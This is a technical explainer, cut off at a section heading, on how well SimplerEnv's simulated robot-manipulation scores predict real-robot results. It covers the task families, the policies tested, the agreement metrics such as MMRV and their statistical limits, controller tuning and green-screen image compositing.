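# How well SimplerEnv simulation scores predict real-robot manipulation results

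## What SimplerEnv simulates and what its scores are meant to predict

SimplerEnv is a collection of simulated scenes for testing programs that control robot arms. Each scene copies a place where researchers already test a real robot, such as a tabletop with a Coke can on it, a cabinet with three drawers, or a sink with an eggplant in it. The programs learned from recordings of real robots, and their scores in the simulated scenes are meant to predict which of them works better in the real ones. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced the scenes as SIMPLER in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), and SimplerEnv is the name of the code.

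A policy is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction ("pick coke can") into robot arm movements, a few times per second. A rollout is one attempt at a task, and the policy's success rate is the share of its rollouts that meet the task's success condition.

### Why test a real robot's policy in simulation

To measure a success rate on a real robot, someone has to set out the objects, start the policy, watch, judge the result and put everything back. *AutoEval*, a 2025 paper on automating this work, identifies human time as the main burden, especially when running enough trials for statistically reliable results. The work also grows as policies become more capable. Evaluators can test a policy that only picks up cans on that task alone, but they need to test a generalist policy on a representative sample of the many instructions it follows.

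Repeating another laboratory's test is even harder. Two laboratories can buy the same objects, but Li and colleagues point out that lighting, camera position and workspace are difficult to standardise. Researchers had previously tried bringing everyone to one physical site, giving remote users access to shared robots, and merging local rankings from several laboratories into a global one. All of these require people to maintain real test setups for years. A simulated scene starts from the same state every time, on anyone's computer. It also runs about seven times faster than real time, because SimplerEnv renders about 3,500 simulation steps per second on one consumer graphics card and each second of robot time takes 500 steps.

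SimplerEnv does real-to-sim evaluation, which means testing in simulation a policy that was trained on real-robot data. Much earlier work on robot arms and simulators was sim-to-real learning, in which a policy is trained in simulation, where attempts are easy to repeat, and then run on a real robot. A flaw in the simulator makes the policy worse in sim-to-real learning, but in real-to-sim evaluation it makes the score less accurate. For example, a policy that grasps real cans reliably may miss the simulated can because the rendered image differs from anything in its training data, and the low score then reflects the rendering.

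Li and colleagues cite work on navigation robots in which policies trained in simulation could exploit the simulator's imperfections. A policy trained only on real data has had no chance to learn to do this.

### The aim is to preserve the order

Li and colleagues' main goal is a strong correlation between simulated and real results in relative performance, and they say explicitly that they do not aim for a one-to-one reproduction of real behaviour. If policy a has a higher success rate than policy b on the real robot, it should also score higher in simulation. Suppose a succeeds in 80% of real trials and b in 50%, but they score 45% and 20% in simulation. Both simulated scores are far too low, but the simulator still meets this goal because a developer using it would choose the better policy.

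A SimplerEnv score of 60% is therefore not a forecast of 60% on the real robot. Li and colleagues call the simulator an imperfect proxy, useful as a quick signal while a team is still improving a policy, but not a replacement for real trials. The documentation of the SimplerEnv code (2024) also describes simulation as a complement to real trials. It lists uses such as choosing between checkpoints (saved copies of one policy at different stages of training) and getting early hints of how a policy might fail.

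Li and colleagues looked for scenes that were "realistic enough" to keep the order of the policies. Such scenes are easier to build than exact digital copies, which would need hand-made models, realistic materials and measured friction for every object. The setup they recommend, Visual Matching, makes the simulated image resemble the real camera image. An alternative, Variant Aggregation, averages scores over scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting, distractors and table textures. To test both setups, they ran paired evaluations, with the same policies performing matching tasks in simulation and on the robot.

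### Two robots and eight task families

The first robot is the Google Robot, which Google's researchers used for their RT series of policies. Its camera is on its head and points down at its arm. The second is the WidowX, a tabletop arm with six joints that appears in BridgeData V2, a public dataset of robot recordings. A Logitech C920 webcam films it from the side. A policy sends the Google Robot three commands per second and the WidowX five. Each command specifies a change in the hand's position and rotation and a setting for the gripper. Between commands, the simulator computes 167 physics steps for the Google Robot and 100 for the WidowX.

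| Robot | Task | Layouts | Real trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Robot | Pick coke can | 3 can orientations × 25 positions on the table | 75 |
| Google Robot | Move one object near another | 5 sets of three objects × 2 triangle patterns × 6 assignments of roles | 60 |
| Google Robot | Open or close a drawer | 9 robot positions × 3 drawers × open or close | 54 |
| Google Robot | Open top drawer and place apple in it | 3 robot positions × 9 apple positions | 27 |
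| WidowX | Put spoon on towel | 12 placements on the corners of a square × 2 spoon orientations | 24 |
| WidowX | Put carrot on plate | As for the spoon and towel | 24 |
| WidowX | Stack green block on yellow block | 12 placements × 2 sizes of square | 24 |
| WidowX | Put eggplant in yellow basket | Random drop into one basin of a sink | 24 stated; the scores fit 30 |

In the can task, the robot has to grasp and lift an empty can that stands or lies alone on the table. In the "move near" task, three objects lie in a triangle, and the robot has to move one near another and leave the third alone. There are six ways to assign these roles. The objects come from a pool of eight: four drinks cans, an orange, an apple, a sponge and a plastic bottle. The apple task is the longest. The policy first receives only the instruction to open the drawer. It receives the instruction to place the apple when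 it signals that it has finished, or when half of the time has run out.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that represent the policies' training datasets. They used mostly rigid objects, because current simulators handle those well. The only cloth is the towel under the spoon.

The number of real eggplant trials stated in the paper is probably wrong. The text says 24, but the three policies' real success rates are 0.000, 0.233 and 0.433, and no whole number of successes out of 24 gives 0.233 or 0.433. Seven and 13 successes out of 30 do. The rates at which the policies grasped the eggplant (0.033, 0.400 and 0.700) also fit 30 trials, as 1, 12 and 21 (our calculation). The simulated scores for the same task fit 24 layouts. Since the comparison uses averages, and the eggplant falls at random anyway, six extra real trials make little difference to it. Real scores on the other seven tasks agree with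 the stated counts, except for one policy's drawer trials, which the operators cut short.

### The policies

Li and colleagues ran six policies on the Google Robot. Three are checkpoints of RT-1, a policy trained on demonstrations from that same robot. According to file names in the SimplerEnv documentation, RT-1 (Converged) was trained for 400,120 steps, RT-1 (15%) for 58,240 and RT-1 (Begin) for 1,120. The fourth policy, RT-1-X, was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset of recordings from many kinds of robot. The fifth, RT-2-X, is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning that it was built from a model pretrained on images and text. The sixth, Octo-Base, is an open-source generalist policy also trained on Open X-Embodiment.

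The WidowX results come from three policies (RT-1-X, Octo-Base and the smaller Octo-Small). That is half as many as for the Google Robot, and each policy had fewer trials.

Operators stopped the real-robot drawer trials of RT-1 (Begin) after two attempts because they judged that the policy might damage the robot. The results table lists its real success rate on the drawers as zero. In simulation, the same checkpoint could run the full set of drawer trials without breaking anything, which is a practical reason for simulated testing apart from speed.

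### How a simulated score comes together

On the real robot, RT-1 (Converged) picked up the can in 64 of 75 trials, a success rate of 0.853. In simulation with Visual Matching, it attempted the same 75 layouts with each of four colourings of the arm and gripper, for a total of 300 rollouts. The published score of 0.857 corresponds to 257 successes (our calculation). Li and colleagues varied the colouring because the real arm's colour changes in the camera image as the arm moves, and some policies react to that. They used only one colouring for the WidowX arm because it looks black in all the videos.

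The Octo policies choose their movements partly at random, so the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time in the same scene. Li and colleagues state that they averaged Octo's simulated scores over three seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) to account for this. That makes 72 rollouts per task for the WidowX, which fits the published scores. It should make 900 for the Google Robot's can task, but the published Octo-Base scores there could all have come from a single seed, which leaves some doubt whether three were used (our calculation).

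Success rates from small samples can vary a lot by chance. LoongForge's *SimplerEnv WidowX Evaluation*, the guide to a tool that runs newer policies on these tasks, reports three identical runs of GR00T, a recent VLA policy, on ten eggplant layouts. The runs gave 8, 9 and 6 successes. The guide recommends at least 30 rollouts before quoting a rate.

Repeating a layout with new colours and seeds reduces this kind of noise but adds no new layouts, and nobody repeated the real trials this way. A WidowX policy's real score comes from 24 trials, so one more or one fewer success changes it by about four percentage points. The real score is therefore often noisier than the simulated score it is used to judge.

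The table adds up to about 1,550 real rollouts by our calculation, counting 30 eggplant trials and the two drawer attempts of RT-1 (Begin). This agrees with the project's web page, which lists roughly 1,500 episodes each from reality and simulation. The simulated figure must count each layout only once, because the Google Robot tasks alone come to more than 5,000 simulated rollouts when all four arm colours are included.

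These counts and scores come from the May 2024 preprint. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025) later published the work under the same title in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning. In the abstract of that version, they report over 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots and eight task families, and again claim a strong correlation.

### SimplerEnv as a benchmark

Researchers now also use SimplerEnv as a benchmark in its own right, running new methods in the simulated scenes and reporting the success rates as results. RoboVerse, a robot-simulation platform, lists 25 SimplerEnv tasks rebuilt in its own framework, counting variants such as the separate drawers.

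*E-TTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its method has a policy propose several actions at each step and uses two other models to pick the best. On three of the simulated WidowX tasks, with a stated 24 trials each, the method raised one VLA policy's average success rate from 6.67% to 39.81%. The paper also includes real-robot tests, but they used a different arm, policy and tasks, so the two sets of results are not a paired evaluation. The simulated gain is evidence of a gain on a real WidowX only to the extent that the agreement between simulated and real results that Li and colleagues measured in 2024 also holds for this new kind of policy.

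In this case, one of the two models that pick the actions had trained partly on data from SimplerEnv. The 2024 policies had not trained in the simulator, so their results cannot show whether this kind of gain would carry over to the real arm.

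## How agreement between simulation and reality is scored

Li and colleagues check whether simulation ranks the policies in the same order as the real robot does. They compare two lists of success rates, one from the real robot and one from simulation, with one entry per policy. For every task, they report the standard Pearson correlation (Pearson r) and the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), a measure they designed for this purpose. The can-picking task under Visual Matching is a good worked example because it has the most real trials per policy.

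| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Simulated minus real | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 | 0.710 | −0.210 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | −0.120 | 0.054 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 | +0.004 | 0.067 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | −0.193 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | −0.123 | 0 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 | 0.027 | −0.106 | 0 |

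The success rates are the published ones, and the last two columns are our calculation.

### Pearson r measures the fit to a straight line

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy i, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over all N policies. Policy i then lies $u_i=R_i-\bar R$ above or below the real average and $v_i=S_i-\bar S$ above or below the simulated one, and

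$$r = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_i u_i^2\big)\big(\sum_i v_i^2\big)}}$$

A policy adds a positive term to the numerator if it is above average in both lists or below average in both, and a negative term if it is above average in only one. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. When r is 1, the points lie exactly on a rising straight line of any slope and height. Halving every simulated score, or subtracting 0.1 from each, leaves r unchanged.

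On the can task, r is 0.976. Researchers had already used r to judge simulators for navigation robots, but Li and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on it alone. First, a simulator can order every policy correctly without the scores falling on a line. Suppose four policies succeed in 20, 40, 60 and 80% of real trials, but in 1, 2, 5 and 80% of simulated ones. A developer could use the simulated scores to pick the better policy from any pair, but r is only 0.80. Second, r does not reflect how widely the real scores are spread. When all the policies perform about equally well on the real robot, small differences between them can change r drastically, and those differences are often noise.

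### Spearman's correlation ignores the size of a mistake

Spearman's rank correlation solves the problem with curves. It replaces each score with its rank, so that only the order matters. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank. In the example with four policies, ρ is 1.

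On the can task, the rank correlation is only 0.77 (our calculation) because simulation reverses the real order of the three best policies. RT-1 (15%) drops from first to third, and RT-1 (Converged) rises from third to first. Their real success rates differ by only 0.067, so a developer who chose the wrong one would reduce real-robot success only slightly.

If simulation had ordered the top three policies correctly but reversed the bottom three, it would have ranked RT-1 (Begin), which picks up the can in 13% of real trials, above RT-1-X, which does so in 76%. The simulator would be much worse, but ρ would still be 0.77. Li and colleagues make the same objection to rank correlations in general, that they ignore the size of the differences in real performance.

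### MMRV weights each mistake by the real difference

MMRV starts from pairs of policies. If simulation and reality disagree about which of two policies is worse, the pair has a rank violation equal to the difference between their real success rates:

$$\mathrm{RankViolation}(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

$$V_i=\max_{j}\,\mathrm{RankViolation}(i,j),\qquad \mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{V_1+V_2+\dots+V_N}{N}$$

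The bold 1 equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero if it is false. $V_i$ is the largest violation for policy i, and MMRV is the average of these values over all N policies.

On the can task, simulation gets three pairs wrong:

- RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%), which differ by 0.067 in reality
- RT-1 (Converged) and RT-2-X, which differ by 0.054
- RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X, which differ by 0.013

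The largest violation is therefore 0.067 for both RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%), and 0.054 for RT-2-X. Simulation orders the other three policies correctly against every policy, so their largest violations are zero. The six values sum to 0.188, and dividing by six gives the published MMRV of 0.031.

For the policy with the best simulated score, the largest violation equals the real success rate a developer loses by choosing it over the policy that performs best on the real robot. RT-1 (Converged) ranks first in simulation, and its real success rate is 0.067 below that of the best policy.

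MMRV can in principle range from 0 to 1, but the real scores limit how high it can go. For these six policies, reversing the entire order would give 0.72, and a random order would give 0.51 on average (our calculation). Li and colleagues also ranked the policies without a simulator, by how accurately each one predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations. That gave an MMRV of 0.412 on this task, far higher than the simulator's 0.031.

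Simulated scores affect MMRV only through their order. Li and colleagues repeated the can task with 16 combinations of can mass and gripper friction. Pearson r ranged from 0.957 to 0.990, but MMRV was 0.031 every time.

If two policies have equal real success rates, their violation is zero whatever happens in simulation. If they tie only in simulation, only the policy that is worse in reality gets a violation, because both comparisons in the formula use a strict "less than". Say policy a succeeds in 80% of real trials and policy b in 50%, and both score 40% in simulation. "b is worse than a" is true in reality but false in simulation, so b has a violation of 0.30. "a is worse than b" is false in both, so a has none. The MMRV of this pair is 0.15, half of what it would be if simulation reversed their order.

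As a result, MMRV only lightly penalizes a simulator that doesn't distinguish between policies. If a simulator gave all six can-picking policies the same score, its MMRV would be 0.28 (our calculation). That is much better than the MMRV of a random ordering, even though identical scores are useless for choosing a policy. Pearson r would be undefined, because its formula would divide by zero.

### Mean bias error shows whether scores are too high or too low

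A simulator can have a high r and a low MMRV while its success rates are all far too low. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, add a measure that shows this. They test policies for a surgical robot in a video model, which generates the camera images that would follow from the policy's actions. Besides r and MMRV they report the mean bias error:

$$\mathrm{MBE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i)$$

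For the can task it is −0.125 (our calculation), so the simulated success rates are on average 12.5 percentage points too low.

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, provide an example where this matters. They reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video and compared three policies on two tasks, both in the reconstruction and on the real robot. MMRV was 0.000 on both tasks, and r was 0.98 and 0.99. But in five of the six comparisons, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one, a gap that r and MMRV do not show. Sato and colleagues call the reconstruction pessimistic about absolute performance.

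Mean bias error can also hide errors, because those in opposite directions cancel out. It doesn't measure whether simulation ranks the policies correctly, either. If every simulated score on the can task were too low by the same 0.125, the ranking would be perfect. The ranking is wrong because the errors are uneven. The simulated score for RT-1 (15%) is 0.210 too low, while the score for RT-1 (Converged) is almost exactly right.

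### The choice of policies changes the result

Four of the six can-picking policies succeed in at least 76% of real trials, and the other two in less than 30%. Leaving out the two weak policies changes the agreement scores considerably. We calculated the figures in this table, except for the published r and MMRV for all six policies.

| Measure | Question it answers | All six policies | Four strongest |
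|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | Do simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones? | 0.976 | 0.62 |
| Spearman's ρ | How closely do the two orders match? | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MMRV | How much real success rate is at stake where the order is wrong? | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Mean bias error | Are simulated scores too high or too low on average? | −0.125 | −0.130 |

Most of the high r comes from the large gap between the strong and the weak policies, which simulation reproduces well. Among the four strongest, simulation correctly places RT-1-X last but gets the order of the other three wrong, with an r of −0.93 across those three.

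MMRV still looks good for the four strongest policies, at 0.047. But these policies are so similar that ranking them at random would give only 0.09 on average, and reversing their order completely would give 0.14 (our calculation). A low MMRV can therefore mean that the simulator orders the policies well or that the policies hardly differ. In both cases a developer loses little by trusting the simulator, which is what Li and colleagues wanted the measure to express. A low MMRV is weaker evidence that the simulator can detect a small improvement.

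Adding policies can also lower MMRV without correcting any ranking mistakes. Li and colleagues added a seventh policy to the can task, an RT-1 trained only on can-picking demonstrations. It succeeded in 68% of real trials and 40% of simulated ones, so the simulation correctly ranked it between RT-1-X and Octo-Base. The same three pairs remained in the wrong order, but MMRV fell from 0.031 to 0.027 because the sum of the violations, 0.188, was divided by seven instead of six. Pearson r worsened from 0.976 to 0.959 because the new point lay further from the fitted line.

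Narrow ranges are also a problem for other simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested policies in a video model under several kinds of changed conditions. All the policies had low success rates on tasks with objects absent from their training data, and the team notes that this made the policies harder to tell apart. The team also used MMRV to rank the conditions by difficulty for a single policy, which is possible because the formula only needs two lists of scores.

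### Three policies are very few

The highest correlation in Li and colleagues' WidowX results is an r of 1.000, for stacking the green block on the yellow one. It comes from these scores:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Octo-Base | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Octo-Small | 0.125 | 0.042 |

Two of the three policies failed every trial in both simulation and reality, so they are the same point on a graph. That leaves two distinct points, and a straight line always fits two points exactly. Octo-Small could have scored anything above zero in simulation and r would still have been 1. Its actual scores correspond to 3 successes in 24 real trials and 3 in 72 simulated ones (our calculation).

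This affects the averages because Li and colleagues calculate r separately for each WidowX task and then take the mean. The mean is 0.85 across all four tasks and 0.80 without block stacking (our calculation).

With so few policies, good agreement can easily be luck. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking is right one time in six. For block stacking, the chance is one in three because the two tied policies can go in either order. With six policies, a random ranking is right one time in 720.

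Pearson r is not much more reliable with only three policies. If their real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven (our calculation). It would exceed 0.98, the value Sato and colleagues found on one of their tasks, about one time in sixteen. Their two tasks gave results in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they used the same three architectures on both.

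### How much of a difference is noise

Even with many policies, each success rate is only an estimate. If a policy's true success rate is p and someone measures it in n independent trials, the standard error of the result is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it is 0.102 with 24 trials, the usual number for the WidowX, and 0.058 with 75 trials, the number for the can task. We calculated all the figures in the rest of this discussion of noise, except the success rates taken from the paper.

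The largest rank violation on the can task is the gap of 0.067 between RT-1 (15%), with 69 successes in 75 real trials, and RT-1 (Converged), with 64. Their standard errors are 0.031 and 0.041. For the difference between them, the squares of the two errors add up, which gives a standard error of 0.052. The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the real trials do not establish that RT-1 (15%) is the better policy. A gap of this size would only reach two standard errors with about 180 trials per policy. (This treats the trials as independent. Both policies faced the same 75 layouts, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise.)

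The gap of 0.013 between RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X is a single trial.

MMRV counts gaps like these as simulator errors even if they arose by chance in the real-robot trials. If the three strongest policies were equally good and simulation ordered the other three correctly, noise in the real trials alone would produce an average MMRV of about 0.016, about half the published 0.031.

Noise does not explain all of the disagreement, however. RT-1 (Converged) scores 0.067 below RT-1 (15%) on the real robot but 0.147 above it in simulation. That is a swing of 0.214, or about 2.5 standard errors even if each simulated score is treated as only 75 rollouts, one per layout. The true order of the two policies is uncertain, but simulation seems to exaggerate how well RT-1 (Converged) performs relative to RT-1 (15%).

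With 24 trials, much larger gaps can be noise. Two policies with success rates around one half have to differ by about 0.29 before the gap reaches two standard errors. On the spoon task, Octo-Small succeeded 10 times and Octo-Base 8 times, a gap of only 0.6 standard errors. Simulation ranks them in the same order, which counts as correct, but the real trials are weak evidence that this is the true order.

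The standard error formula gives zero for a policy that never succeeds, even though a policy with no successes in 24 trials could have a true success rate of up to about 12% (at 95% confidence). In the real block-stacking trials, Octo-Small succeeded three times and Octo-Base never did. If the two policies were equally good at the task, Octo-Small would still get all three successes about one time in nine.

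### Combining several tasks

Researchers usually want one figure for a whole simulator. They can calculate r for each task and average the results, as Li and colleagues do, or pool the scores from all tasks and calculate r once.

*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods that use videos of people to help train robots. It tests each method on four tasks and pools the results into 16 pairs of simulation and real-robot scores. Across these pairs, Pearson r is 0.894, Spearman's ρ is 0.851 and MMRV is 0.06.

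Pooling provides more points, but it mixes agreement about which tasks are hard with agreement about which methods are better. A simulator that reproduces the differences in task difficulty will have a high pooled r even if its scores don't show which method is better at any given task. In Xiao and colleagues' simulated results, the methods' average success rate is 65% at putting a mug on a plate and 13% at putting a ring-shaped block on a peg. Differences between tasks account for about 73% of the variation in their simulated success rates (our calculation), so the pooled r could be high mainly because the same tasks are hard in simulation and reality. Pooled MMRV has a similar problem because it includes comparisons that no developer has to make, such as one method on the mug task against another on the peg task.

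Another difference is that SimplerEnv tests the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, while Xiao and colleagues used each training method to produce a separate policy for each setting. Their figures therefore show whether simulation ranks training methods correctly.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead averages scores calculated separately for each task. Over seven tasks in scenes reconstructed from video, it reports a mean r of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018. Averaging removes the effect of task difficulty because each r compares policies on a single task. But each r then depends on only five pretrained policies for the four easier tasks and three fine-tuned ones for the three harder tasks.

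Scoring the steps within each task separately raised the mean r from 0.90 to 0.95. A policy can fail a long task because of one difficult step, and scoring by step gives it credit for the steps it completed before that. This is a sensible way to get more information from the same rollouts, especially when most policies would otherwise score close to zero. However, good agreement on individual steps does not guarantee good agreement on finished tasks.

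### Putting an interval around the agreement

Li and colleagues report r and MMRV without confidence intervals. The Fisher transformation is a standard way to approximate an interval for r. It assumes that the policies are a random sample from a larger population with normally distributed scores. These policies were not chosen at random, so the resulting intervals are only a rough guide. We calculated all the intervals here.

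| Comparison | Points | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can task, all six policies | 6 | 0.976 | 0.79 to 0.997 |
| Can task, four strongest policies | 4 | 0.62 | −0.84 to 0.99 |
| Xiao and colleagues, pooled | 16 | 0.894 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Any task with three policies | 3 | any | none |

The formula doesn't work with three policies because it divides by the square root of N − 3, which is zero. The interval for the four strongest policies is so wide that it excludes almost no values of r. For the pooled result, Xiao and colleagues report p < 0.001, so an r this high would be very unlikely if simulated and real scores were unrelated. The pooled interval is probably too narrow, since scores from the same task or the same method are not independent.

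MMRV has no such textbook formula, but resampling could estimate its uncertainty. The *SimplerEnv* code includes every policy's real-robot success rates, along with functions for calculating both measures. Anyone could use the published rates and trial counts to draw new success counts at random, recalculate MMRV, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results would show how much MMRV depends on chance in the rollouts. It would not show how much MMRV depends on which policies Li and colleagues tested, which would take paired trials with more policies to measure.

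## How Visual Matching copies the real robot's motion and camera view

A policy's simulated score is informative only if the simulated arm moves as the real arm would and the camera image resembles the images the policy was trained on. Li and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Visual Matching and Variant Aggregation handle motion the same way and differ only in how they handle the image.

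### From a command to a movement

For every command to the Google Robot, the simulated controller adds the commanded change in position and rotation to the hand's current pose, calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there, and plans a smooth path to those angles. The path must stay within limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). At every physics step, the controller gives the joints the next point on the path as their target.

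Each simulated joint then behaves like a damped spring. The torque that drives it is

$$\tau = p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its speed, $p$ the stiffness and $d$ the damping. If the stiffness is too low, the arm lags behind its target. If the damping is too low, it overshoots.

On the Google Robot, lag can add up because each new command starts from the hand's actual position. A hand that covers only 90% of every commanded step ends up well short of the can. The arm also often has little time to finish a movement. Commands come a third of a second apart, and in that time the acceleration limit lets a joint at rest turn only about 3 degrees and stop again (our calculation, assuming the limits are in radians). The WidowX controller instead adds each change in position to the previous target, so lag in one step doesn't shift later targets.

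### Tuning the arm on recorded motion

Li and colleagues used system identification, tuning the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm's controller until recorded actions reproduced the recorded real motion. They did this because the simulated arm followed the real motion inaccurately and missed the can when they used the stiffness and damping values from the real robot's controller.

The SimplerEnv team took a small sample of recordings from the two robots' public demonstration datasets, so they didn't have to collect new data. Each recording contains the commands and the real hand's poses. The team replayed the commands in simulation from the same starting pose and compared the simulated hand's path with the real one. No policy runs during the replay and nothing corrects the arm when it drifts, so any difference comes from the simulated arm and its controller.

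Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $R_i$ be the real hand's position and rotation at step i, and $\mathbf{x}'_i$ and $R'_i$ those of the simulated hand. For a recording of T steps, the errors are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transl}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}'_i\rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\,\lVert R_i-R'_i\rVert_F\right)$$

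$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sysid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transl}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}$$

The translation error is the average distance between the two hands. In the rotation error, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries, and the whole expression equals half the angle between the two rotations, in radians. Because the two errors are added, their units determine how much each counts. If positions are in metres, a 1 cm translation error counts as much as a rotation error of about 1.1 degrees (our calculation).

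Li and colleagues used simulated annealing to find the stiffness and damping with the lowest total error. This random search keeps changes that reduce the error, but sometimes accepts ones that increase it so that it doesn't get stuck at the first fairly good solution. They ran three rounds, and each later round searched a narrower range around the best values so far. With the tuned values, the simulated arm grasped the can when they replayed the commands from a demonstration.

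### Does better tracking improve the ranking?

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the tuned stiffness and damping and repeating the can task under Visual Matching. They compared the total tracking error (the control loss) with MMRV, which is 0 when simulation makes no ranking mistakes.

| Controller | Control loss | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by system identification | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| Changed, setting 1 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
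| Changed, setting 2 | 0.432 | 0.100 |

MMRV rises with the control loss, as expected. But a random ranking of the six can-picking policies would have an average MMRV of 0.51, so even the worst of these controllers preserved most of the order. The evidence is also thin, because the comparison covers only three controllers on one task with one robot. Three MMRV values would fall in the same order as three losses by chance one time in six. Li and colleagues published no success rates for the changed controllers, so it is unclear which policies swapped places.

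The loss values are mainly useful for comparing the three settings, because the paper doesn't say how it combines the losses from several recordings. If 0.131 is an average in the units above, it could mean an error of 5 cm combined with one of about 9 degrees (our calculation), which would be a lot for a hand closing around a can.

*X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for generalist policies, also tunes only the controller, but does so more carefully. It splits its recordings into three sets: one for the search, one for choosing between candidate settings, and one for measuring the final error. It also reports position error in millimetres and rotation error in degrees instead of adding them together. Li and colleagues don't describe such a split, so it's unclear how well their simulated arm follows motions that weren't used for tuning.

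Stiffness and damping may also be the wrong parameters to tune. A real joint has friction, and its motor adds inertia. If the simulated joint lacks these, the search can only compensate with unrealistic stiffness and damping, which may fit less well for faster or slower movements. *REALM* (2025), another simulated benchmark, keeps the controller settings of its real seven-joint arm and instead fits each joint's friction and added motor inertia, 14 numbers in all. It also compares joint angles rather than only the hand's pose, which is a stricter test because a seven-joint arm can hold its hand in the same pose with its elbow in different positions.

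*X2Real* suggests adding friction and inertia to the search in stages, because the effects of some of these quantities are too similar for the search to separate. It also recommends recording movements closer to the actual task and measuring forces. The loss function Li and colleagues use includes only the hand's pose, so it can't show directly whether the simulated fingers press on an object as hard as the real ones.

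How closely a simulator can match an arm may depend on the arm's controller. *Tune to Learn* (2026) studied the opposite direction, training policies in simulation and running them on a real arm with various controller settings. Higher stiffness and higher damping both predicted a larger difference between simulated and real motion. In the reaching tasks, this difference seemed to arise mainly because the real arm brought the policy into situations its training hadn't covered, rather than because the controller was unstable. In real-to-sim evaluation, a small tracking error could similarly change the next camera image, so that the policy reacts to an image it wouldn't have seen on the real robot.

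### Building the camera image

Making a rendered room look like a particular laboratory takes a lot of work on materials and lighting. Visual Matching avoids most of this work by using a photograph for everything the robot doesn't touch. Li and colleagues call this green-screening, after the film technique.

They start with the first frame of a video from a real trial and erase the robot and the loose objects with an online image-editing tool, which fills the gaps with plausible background. This leaves a photograph of the empty scene, $I_{\text{real}}$. The simulator renders its own image, $I_{\text{sim}}$, and because it knows which object each pixel belongs to, it can also produce a mask M. The mask is 1 wherever the robot arm or an object that the robot can move is visible, and 0 everywhere else. The policy receives the combined image

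$$I' = M\odot I_{\text{sim}} + (1-M)\odot I_{\text{real}}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In the can task, the policy therefore sees a rendered arm and a rendered can on a photographed table. The can rests on a simulated table that the photograph hides. In the drawer tasks, the cabinet is part of the rendered foreground because its drawers have to move.

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.base_env* is a reusable version of this step based on SimplerEnv. The user supplies only one still photograph per camera and a list of objects to keep. The code scales each photograph to the size of the camera image when it sets up the scene. In every new frame, it then copies the photograph over all pixels that don't belong to a listed object. A debugging mode blends the rendered scene and the photograph equally so the user can check whether they line up.

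The simulated scene has to line up with the real photograph. If the simulated table is a few centimetres higher than the photographed one appears to be, a can on it will seem to float. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated robot and camera until the edges of tables and cabinets, and the gripper in its starting position, roughly matched the real image. Where they didn't know a camera's optical properties, they estimated them from a video frame.

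A photographed background wasn't always enough, because the policies also reacted to the colours and textures of the objects and the robot. For objects that looked clearly different from the real ones, Li and colleagues transferred the texture from a photograph:

1. They cut the object out of a real image with a segmentation model.
2. They placed the simulated object roughly where it appears in the image, and an optimisation program then adjusted its pose until its outline matched.
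3. They projected the photographed colours back onto the simulated object's surface.
4. If they also needed the sides that the photograph doesn't show, an image-generating model could supply those views.

The robot arm needed less work because its simulated textures already resembled the real ones. Li and colleagues copied colour values from real images with an ordinary paint program. The simulated Google Robot has four colourings, each matching the arm's appearance in a different phase of a task. Averaging results over the four colourings matters most for Octo-Base, whose success depends heavily on the arm's colour.

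### Testing the parts of the image on the drawer tasks

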